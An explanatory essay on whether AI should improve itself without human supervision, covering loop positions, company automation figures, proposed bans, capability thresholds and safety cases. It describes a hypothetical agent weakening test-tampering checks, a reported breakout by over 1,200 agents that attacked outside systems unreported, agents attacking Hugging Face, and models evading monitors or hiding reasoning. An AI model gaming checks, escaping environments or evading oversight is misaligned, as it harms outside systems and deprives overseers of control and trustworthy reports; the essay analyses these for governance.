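# Whether AI systems should improve themselves without human supervision, and who should decide

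## What people still decide when AI helps to build AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their existing models to do much of the work of building new ones. The models write code, run experiments and check results, while people choose the aims and approve what comes out. No developer claims to have handed over the whole job. Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, discussed that possibility in *The Biggest Decision Yet*, a Guardian interview of 1 December 2025. He expects that between 2027 and 2030 people will have to decide whether to let AI systems train and improve themselves on their own. He thinks this could lead to a beneficial "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of ever more capable systems, or to humans losing control. He wants society at large and some form of international governance to have a part in the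 decision.

AI development may become fully autonomous gradually, rather than through the single decision that Kaplan's wording suggests. Building a model takes many decisions, and people can give them up one at a time. A company could in principle reach full autonomy without anyone having chosen it, so it is useful to list the decisions people still make.

### From goal to release

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, divides AI research and development into six phases (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing, communicating) and more than sixty tasks. A simpler sequence of seven decisions is enough for most governance questions. A person or an AI system has to choose the goal, design the experiments, write the code, launch the training run (the long computation that creates or changes a model), judge the results, adopt the new model for the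 company's own work, and release it to customers.

At each of these links, people can be in one of three positions. A person is *in the loop* if each step needs their approval, and *on the loop* if the system proceeds by itself while they watch and can intervene. People are *out of the loop* if no one approves the steps or watches the system.

| Decision | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
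|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | A research lead picks the problem and the measure of success | A model picks problems and starts on them; a lead reads the list and can strike items off | A model sets its own research agenda |
| Designing experiments | A researcher approves each design before it uses any computing time | AI agents design and queue experiments; a researcher can cancel them | Agents design, run and drop experiments that no person sees |
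| Writing code | An engineer reads every change before it enters the codebase | Changes enter after automated checks; an engineer can reverse them | Models write, review and accept the code |
| Launching the run | A named person authorises the start | The run starts by itself; staff watch it and can stop it | Models start, stop and restart runs without telling anyone |
| Judging results | A researcher decides whether the change worked | A model decides and acts; a researcher can overrule it | The model's verdict feeds straight into the next experiment |
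| Adopting the model internally | Managers approve its use after tests | The new model replaces the old one once it passes; staff can switch back | The new model takes over the building of its successor |
| Releasing it | Executives weigh the safety evidence and decide | Release goes ahead on schedule unless someone objects | A model decides what customers get, and when |

For self-improvement, a developer's decision to use a new model in its own research matters more than the later decision to release it. Once the developer adopts the model, it starts writing the code and running the experiments for the next one, whether or not customers ever see it. Release gets most of the public attention because that is when outsiders first encounter a model.

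One project can also mix the three positions. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using software tools) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how far they closed the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents formed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which left them very little to do afterwards. In the terms of the table,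 people were in the loop for the goal and more or less out of it for the experiments. This division of labour is more informative than the 97% figure, which is hard to rely on because Anthropic concedes that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### One change under three arrangements

A hypothetical case shows why the difference matters. Suppose a developer is partway through training a model on programming problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scores well. A grader checks on every attempt that the program passes its tests and that the model has not tampered with them. The second check is slow, so an AI agent managing the run proposes applying it to only one attempt in ten. The agent reports that in a small trial the model learned a fifth faster with no loss of score.

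When a person must approve each change, an engineer reads the proposal before it takes effect. She may well notice that "no loss of score" is weak evidence, because a model that had learned to tamper would also score well. She can ask for another trial, with the full check restored at the end to show what the model had been doing. That takes perhaps a day on expensive hardware, as well as her attention. If forty such proposals arrive each morning, she will probably begin to approve them based on the summary alone.

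With a person on the loop, the agent makes the change at two in the morning and posts a note. At nine the engineer finds the note next to a chart of rising scores. She can stop the run and go back to an earlier saved version, but the chart looks the same whether the model is learning to program or learning to cheat, so she has no particular reason to do so. A person watching in this way can catch a fault only if it shows up in what they are looking at, and in time to act on it.

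Without people involved, the agent makes the change, a second model compares the scores and keeps the change, and the company uses the finished model internally, including to review proposed changes to the next training run. If the finished model did learn to tamper with tests, the reviewer now has that fault. People could still find it later through an audit, but the process doesn't require one.

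Real work already happens near the middle arrangement. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated the debugging flag that caused the crash, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally have expected. Such delegation seems hard to object to, but the time saved grows as the person does less, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

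### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The idea behind Kaplan's choice is much older than the companies now facing it. In a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added the condition that the first such machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

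This process is now called *recursive self-improvement*. AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same, and the process is "full" when no person takes part. In the modern version, a system can start the process once it beats people at AI research, or at enough of that work, whereas Good's version required it to beat them at everything. Anthropic reserves the term for the full version, an AI system that could design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Others use the term more loosely. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, a news report on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, explains it as AI systems contributing to the development of more advanced versions of themselves. By that definition it is already under way, so people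 who disagree about whether it has begun may only be disagreeing about what the term means.

*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a wider term, "AI R&D automation", for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. Some experts regard this automation as a mundane extension of existing software tools, and they seem to be right about much of it. Programmers have used programs to write programs for decades, and an assistant that completes a line of code or finds a stray debugging flag doesn't change who makes any of the decisions in the table.

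Assistance becomes full recursive self-improvement only if two further conditions are met. Each round must produce a model that is better at the work of the next round, and no person may be needed to give direction in between. The first condition is at least partly met today. Anthropic told prospective investors that successive versions of Claude speed up the development of later ones. The second is not met, according to Anthropic, which reports large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals and says these gaps are what separate current AI from a system that could build its successor.

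### How much of the work AI does now

AI's share of the work is easiest to measure in code. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company accepted into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Business Standard, citing the listing documents, reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026.

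The two figures may not count the same thing, so they may not show a rise of ten points in four months. The May figure is a share of lines merged into production. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't define "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, so the word could mean a line, an edit or a whole batch of changes. The company also didn't make clear how much of the generated code is used without human edits. When it published the 80% figure, Anthropic noted that its leaders had already publicly estimated 90% or more, on a count that included scripts and experimental code.

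Figures for the volume of code need the same care, because lines of code are a poor guide to progress. By Anthropic's count, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". For the three months to the end of September, it gave investors a figure of more than 45 times the 2024 average. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The baselines differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

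They are also a poor guide to who is deciding, for which Epoch AI's scale is more useful. It rates each research task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1, it is occasionally useful. At 2, it assists, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything. At 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction, and at 4, it "leads". At 5, it is autonomous, with little or no human involvement from start to finish. Anthropic applied the scale to its own work using internal records, including Slack messages. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and other reporters. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and that none of the work Anthropic measured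 had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. The 26% may soon be out of date, since Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a further report on the company's pace within weeks of METR's findings in early November.

At level 4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. The word "leads" suggests more independence than this definition gives the AI. The person is on the loop during the work and in the loop at the end, so the 26% is not the share of research that runs without people. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Because the scale rates each task separately, a company's score could also rise a lot without any change in who makes the few decisions that steer all the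 others.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says its staff still decide what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to enlarge, halt or release a system. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour; before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. These figures measure effort rather than results, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' output. OpenAI's next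 goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which it says would still work under human supervision.

These numbers can't be compared across companies because they measure different things: a share of code, a share of tasks at a given level of independence, and a length of task. All of them come from the companies themselves. Anthropic told investors that third parties had not independently verified several of its operating metrics, and the 90% figure rests on the same kind of internal record. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Both companies also rely on AI to decide whether an AI agent has succeeded at a task. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and Infobae reports a trade publication's remark that the 90% figure also serves as advertising for it. Still, both companies say that AI does more and more of the execution while people keep the judgement.

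It is harder to say how firmly people hold on to these decisions. From real research sessions in early 2026, Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The company's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The choice of moments favored the models, however. On another 127, where the researcher's next move had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test supports the narrower claim that the models could often have caught a researcher's mistake, and that they got better at this within half a year.

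### Three futures

Anthropic's three scenarios for what comes next differ mainly in what happens to research judgement. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because more computing and data don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. AI roughly like today's then spreads through the economy. This scenario would give governments the most time to adapt, but Anthropic thinks it unlikely because no capability it can measure has levelled off yet.

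In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. A company of a hundred people might then do the work of ten thousand or more, limited mainly by the steps that still require people. Anthropic believes the evidence points to this scenario.

The third is full recursive self-improvement. Computing power sets the pace, and people shift to overseeing and verifying a laboratory that AI systems run. Anthropic is least certain here about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Models might be able to solve the problem themselves, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. But the rare failures of today's models might instead compound as each generation builds the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

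Kaplan's choice is between the second future and the third. Anthropic does not specify the point at which the second becomes the third. OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks".

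## The case for forbidding unsupervised self-improvement

OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and some people think this is reason enough to forbid it. They argue that an unsupervised process may run faster than people can correct it, that a fault in one model may pass to the next, and that the harm may be permanent. They conclude that anyone who wants to start the process must first show that it is safe.

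### The argument

One worry is that AI could improve itself faster than people can correct it. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press story of September 2026, he said that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than humans do. People still need time to notice a fault, trace its cause and decide what to do. If a new model arrives every few weeks, it may be at work before anyone has understood the last one.

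Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* He said a system would have to improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. If he is right, forbidding unsupervised self-improvement would sacrifice very little, since it wouldn't have worked anyway, though forbidding the steps that lead up to it could still sacrifice a great deal.

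The model that learned to tamper with its tests and then reviewed changes to the next training run best illustrates the claim about inherited faults. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain adds that developers might ask each new model to refine the definition of "better", so that descendants a few generations on could be quite unlike the first. A fault in that definition would be hard to spot, because every later model would score well by the faulty standard. Zittrain thinks the same difficulty shows how hard it is to get such a process going. A more capable model might catch faults its predecessor missed, as Claude could often catch a researcher's wrong turn, but only if it doesn't share those faults and is disposed to report them. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes an incident in which more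 than 1,200 agents broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems, and none of them alerted a researcher.

The argument depends mainly on irreversibility. This concern is central to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They accept that humanity would probably survive most of the dangers of advanced AI, including economic upheaval, cyberattacks and new biological weapons. Systems able to disempower people permanently are different, because nobody would be left able to correct the mistake. People usually learn to manage a technology from its accidents. A regulator can withdraw a harmful drug and tighten the rules for the next one, but cannot do the same after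 an accident that permanently removes people's ability to respond.

People can reverse self-improvement as long as they control the computers, because they can stop a run and return to an earlier saved version. It becomes irreversible only once a model can prevent them from doing so, or has already done something they can't undo. So whether the premise holds depends on how capable the models are as well as on how little people supervise them, and it would not hold for an unsupervised loop among weak models.

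If unsupervised self-improvement could cause permanent harm, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence of safety before allowing it. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They call this unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power guard against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. But the 10% figure is a matter of opinion, and it covers the danger from advanced AI in general, not how much of that danger comes from removing human supervision.

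### Three kinds of prohibition

The mildest proposal is to require a person to approve each improvement. Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, endorsed such a rule at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that no AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". The signatories counted creating new systems of similar or greater ability as improvement, so the rule covers a model that builds its successor.

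Read literally, this is stricter than it first appears. The words "be able to" restrict a system's capabilities as well as its actions. "Assistance" implies that a person takes part in the work, so a signature at the end might not be enough. The signatories also make developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross the line, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

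Other proposals would forbid the activity until someone has shown that it is safe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes the best known of these, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute organised. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Russell, who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But safety measures alone could not satisfy the statement, because it also requires public support, and a public that understood the evidence might still refuse.

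The Statement applies to superintelligence however it is built. A company could remove people from its research entirely and still comply, provided it stopped short of superintelligence. A team of humans pursuing superintelligence without any help from AI would break the rule. The threshold is also uncertain. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the text introducing the Statement, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, has "essentially all cognitive tasks". A developer would reach Hardin's threshold sooner.

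MIRI's draft shows what such a ban would require in practice. It measures training in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. States would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than was used to train several near-frontier models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The draft caps further training of older, larger models at 10²³ FLOP so that developers could not use them to get around the limit. The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving misalignment problems and a settled consensus that the methods will work on superintelligence.

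The draft also restricts research, though its drafters concede that doing so is "normally a bad idea". They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about a ninth as much in two years, so a fixed limit on computing would allow steadily more capable systems. Sudden advances are even harder to plan for. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The draft would therefore require states to stop work on better ways of training general-purpose models, on training spread across sites outside monitored facilities, and on more efficient AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish research that the treaty body classed as prohibited.

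Aguirre's objection is more sweeping in tone, but his institute's formal demand is conditional. He said of companies' progress towards full autonomy, "I think this is probably the worst idea in the history of humanity." Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, asks governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now and until research has made it safe. A group of civil-society organisations made much the same request in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) and also asked for an independently verified threshold. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, planned a bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

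A permanent ban has no such condition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that their bills were still in committee. The bills would permanently outlaw superintelligence and restrict systems that could help create it. A separate, temporary pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The argument from irreversibility supports waiting for evidence. Justifying a permanent ban also requires the claim that no evidence could ever be good enough, or that superintelligence isn't worth having even if it is safe.

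### What each would stop today

Nobody has applied these texts to a developer's actual records, so the entries below are inferences from their wording.

| Use of AI in AI research | Approval rule (Beijing) | Ban until safety is shown (MIRI draft) | Permanent ban (Sanders–Casar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes code and an engineer reviews it | Allowed | Stopped if the code makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train | Allowed, unless the model counts as one that could help create superintelligence |
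| A model leads a research task and a person approves the result | Allowed | As above | As above |
| Agents run experiments that change a model, with no approval of each change | Stopped | As above | As above |
| People authorise the training of a new frontier model | Allowed | Stopped above 10²⁴ FLOP | Stopped during the temporary pause |
| A model builds its successor with no person involved | Stopped | Stopped if the run or the research crosses the limits | Stopped during the pause, and afterwards if it leads to superintelligence |

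The approval rule would not affect most of the work that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, because both companies say that people still direct or approve it. It would interfere more with the plans of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the Los Angeles Times story, Musk said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving its Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027.

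MIRI's draft treaty would stop most frontier AI development, whether or not it is supervised, including work that people do entirely by themselves. In August 2025, its drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own work, so governments could concentrate on the training of new ones. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, states would also have to control how people run existing models, by more invasive means. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development. That is well short of automating it, but it makes the simpler version of the treaty, focused on training new models, harder to defend.

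### Three objections

Some critics doubt that anyone can define what a ban would cover. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. If that is self-improvement, a ban would catch ordinary programming. Supporters can reply that the extreme case, in which nobody takes part in building the successor, is clear enough. Intermediate cases are harder to classify, such as an engineer who formally approves forty changes a morning from their summaries.

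Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting computation. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is easy to define and measure, though limiting it would stop harmless large models along with dangerous ones. Their limits on research are vaguer, because an international body would have to decide which methods bring superintelligence materially closer. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson tries to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, but whether anyone can do so precisely enough for enforcement is still disputed. This is a serious problem for rules that depend on how much people contribute, but much less of a problem for a cap on computing.

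A second complaint is that a ban forgoes cures and discoveries. Jeff Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, expects the technology to be "massively net beneficial". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also cited great benefits when he rejected a pause in a 30 November 2026 post, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Supporters of a ban answer that medicine needs good tools, not superintelligence. Aguirre has argued on the Future of Life Institute's podcast for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. MIRI's draft expressly permits research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and climate modelling, and lets people keep using existing models.

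The exemptions address only part of the complaint, because they don't help with any discoveries that need more capable general models. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities. Patients who die during a long halt can't be compensated later. The size of the loss depends on the rule. Requiring approval takes researchers' time, a conditional ban delays some discoveries, and a permanent ban gives up whatever only superintelligence could provide.

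Forbidding unsupervised self-improvement might mean losing some safety research. Clune thinks self-improving systems could help make AI development safer, and OpenAI says that an automated researcher could also work on alignment. Scher and colleagues grant that this might succeed, given far more caution than the field now shows, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This seems a good reason not to count on automated safety research, though not to refuse all help from models whose work people can check.

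The last objection is that only the scrupulous would obey. Clune thinks self-improving AI is inevitable, so careful people should build it. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not get there first. Scher and colleagues largely accept the premise. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years. They propose a coalition, led by both countries, that would track AI chips, inspect data centres and sanction those who refuse, but they say the political will for this does not exist. There is some sign of Chinese interest, at least in the milder rule. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, officials who met the scientists in Beijing in 2024 expressed enthusiasm for the red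 lines.

The objection therefore counts heavily against a ban in one country, but less against a treaty if states can verify it. Broader prohibitions are also easier to verify. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. Inspectors could find a large data centre from its size and power use, but they would struggle to establish whether the engineer who approved a change had read it.

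## The case for letting developers widen autonomy step by step

Supporters of staged autonomy would let developers hand over more research work to AI in steps, on condition that they wait for evidence from each step before taking the next. Their case starts from the developer's advantage over outside inspectors. The company holds the logs, the earlier versions of the model and the records of recent failures, so it can find out far more easily than an inspector whether an engineer read the change she approved.

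### Why go on building

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the fullest case in *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September 2026. He describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations, and he doubts anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he thinks being able to check whether an alignment method has worked arguably matters even more than the method itself.

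If he is right, forbidding the work until someone has shown that it is safe would also forbid building the systems that much of the evidence would have to come from. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that plainly went against the spirit of their training. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that combination from first principles.

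The same incident also shows a drawback of learning this way, since it involved another company's systems. People could study the incident because they were still in control afterwards, and supporters of prohibition don't assume that will always be the case.

Pachocki gives two further reasons for continuing. First, safety methods have tended to come out of the work that makes models stronger. For instance, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once they had built models that reason in writing. Second, he expects people to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop hostile agents. He calls this the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

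Pachocki's principle is that "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety." Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, paraphrased this as development moving as quickly as confidence in safety allows. That paraphrase turns his upper limit on speed into a target, though a company could respect the limit by going much slower. Pachocki says he isn't recommending a great acceleration of AI research, and he believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

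OpenAI as a company also opposes full self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, says that "pacing" development does not mean stopping it, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

A company's staff may become more confident in an AI system because the evidence has improved, or because a rival has released something better and they badly want to catch up. Outsiders can't tell which, so developers have tried to tie their confidence to things that other people could in principle check, namely thresholds, written safety arguments and named reviewers.

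### The thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stated safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that the policies set conditions for halting development if a developer's safeguards could not manage the risk. The most detailed thresholds for AI research ability are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI added a second set, for loss of control, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

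The Anthropic and Google DeepMind entries below date from 2025. They show how those companies designed their rules but are not a guide to the rules in force now. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and weakened its pledge to pause.

| Policy and date | Ability that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High (April 2025) | The same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
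| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical (April 2025) | "Capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)": either "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" of 2024, sustained for several months | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 2 (May 2026) | Roughly equal to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks; can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning | No deployment unless OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |
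| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 3 (May 2026) | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control | As above |
| Anthropic (May 2025, since replaced) | Able to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A written case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model able to replace any team of AI researchers at Google | A response plan that internal councils review and approve |

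The only safeguard OpenAI lists for its High threshold for self-improvement is security, which makes the model harder to steal but doesn't limit how the company uses it in its own research. The High threshold for cybersecurity is stricter because it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI describes the High level for self-improvement as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the investments it will need at the Critical level.

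The speed test in OpenAI's Critical threshold comes late. It requires a generation of progress, such as the one from o1 to o3, to take one-fifth of the usual time, and the faster pace to last for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies that such a step took about twenty weeks in 2024. If a four-week pace lasted three months, the company would have built about three new generations, each possibly using the one before, before the test confirmed that the threshold had been crossed. The other test, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning, but OpenAI attaches no number to it. Whether any model has crossed either line is disputed because it depends on how progress is measured.

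The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company that must stop also sets the standard for restarting. The framework elsewhere requires safeguards for a Critical model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which is more demanding than specifying them. OpenAI made its first Critical finding in September 2026, for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. Its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also set out stronger safeguards for releasing the model, so a Critical finding does not necessarily prevent release.

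OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. The whole framework may change soon, since OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

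### The safety case

Thresholds show when a developer needs better safeguards, but not whether its current ones are good enough. To judge that, developers have borrowed the safety case, which British nuclear regulation formally introduced in 1965. The underlying demand, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), is that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

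A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. Suppose a developer claims that a coding model will not tamper with its tests during a training run. The evidence might be that engineers examined 1,000 attempts from a trial and found no tampering. The developer would then have to argue that this is enough, which would be difficult. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no tampering in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000, or about 30,000 cases in a run of ten million attempts. The developer would also have to address the chance that the engineers missed some tampering, or that the model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

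OpenAI's framework lists five kinds of claim that a developer could try to establish about a model that might be misaligned: the model can't do the harm on its own, it has good values, it follows instructions reliably, oversight would catch it, or it lacks the access it would need. The first claim gets harder to defend with each generation of models, and Pachocki reports that reading models' reasoning is becoming a less dependable check. Developers therefore have to rely more on the model's values and on restricting its access, but a model needs some access to do their research.

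On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for using safety cases in frontier reinforcement learning. Altman had said earlier that month that older frameworks focused on releasing finished models, but that the company now prepares a safety case before certain training runs it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly.

Many of the technical safeguards concern what training rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean their training tasks with both AI agents and manual review, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with set levels of this recognition blocking further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest.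 Developers should also use versions of the model saved partway through training to attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models train).

Under the operating rules described in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

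OpenAI had already adopted a version of that last rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol, a predecessor of Astra. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

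To help with investigating incidents, the guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody, including an agent, can alter them. They also recommend recording everything a model has been used for, such as generating training data or grading other models. If that model later turns out to be misaligned, engineers can use the record to trace and remove its effects. This is the most direct answer so far to the worry about inherited faults, though it works only after somebody has noticed a fault.

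OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. This is a problem for staged autonomy, which relies on evidence from one step to justify the next. If each step brings behaviour that the previous one didn't show, the evidence is weakest when the developer wants to move up. Small steps reduce the problem without removing it, and nobody has shown how small they would need to be.

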